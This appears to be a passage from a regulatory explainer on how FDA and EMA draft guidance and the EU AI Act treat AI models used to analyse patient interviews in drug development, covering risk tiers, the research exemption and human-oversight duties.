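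The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* guidance sets out typical, non-binding steps for analysing interviews, and companies can use another approach if it meets the legal requirements. The agency's main document on AI, the draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, a trade-press report, describes the draft's seven steps, which start with defining the question and the model's exact role, and include planning and carrying out tests of the model's credibility.

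The draft doesn't cover the hospital's discharge study. It might cover the company's interviews, because the questionnaire would help show whether the drug works, but the model's role is indirect. The company should ask the FDA before the trial starts, while it can still change the questionnaire.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) draft *Reflection paper on patient experience data* (2025) defines such data more strictly, as data that directly reflect a patient's or carer's experience, "without input or interpretation by a healthcare professional, third party" or AI-based device. Technical validation and aggregation during collection don't count as interpretation. EMA planned to adopt the final text in the second quarter of 2026.

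The most sensible reading of the definition is that the patient's words are the data and the themes are an analysis of them. A literal reading would exclude the senior analyst's themes as well as the model's, but the draft also lists interviews as a way to collect such data and asks for robust analysis, so EMA can't mean that nobody may interpret them. A company should therefore keep the patient's words separate from the themes and be able to produce the words behind each theme. EMA also offers advice on new methods, including AI-based ones, before a company relies on them.

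The EMA and FDA issued 10 joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agencies call for a risk-based approach throughout a product's life. Under that approach, reviewers would check interview analysis much more thoroughly for a trial's main outcome measure than for an early study of what patients find difficult.

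### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is binding law, and it treats only some hospital AI tools as high-risk. A system is usually high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do, or because its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. That list includes triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not coding research interviews.

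Article 2 also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A program that a university built only to analyse interviews would probably qualify. A commercial chatbot is made for general use, so it wouldn't qualify, but using one to code interviews still wouldn't normally be high-risk.

The answer could change if the hospital used the tool for something else, such as analysing conversations with new patients to decide who was eligible for a pharmacist's visit. That would be care rather than research, and the hospital would need legal advice on whether the use was high-risk.

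Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and override their output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for products such as medical devices.
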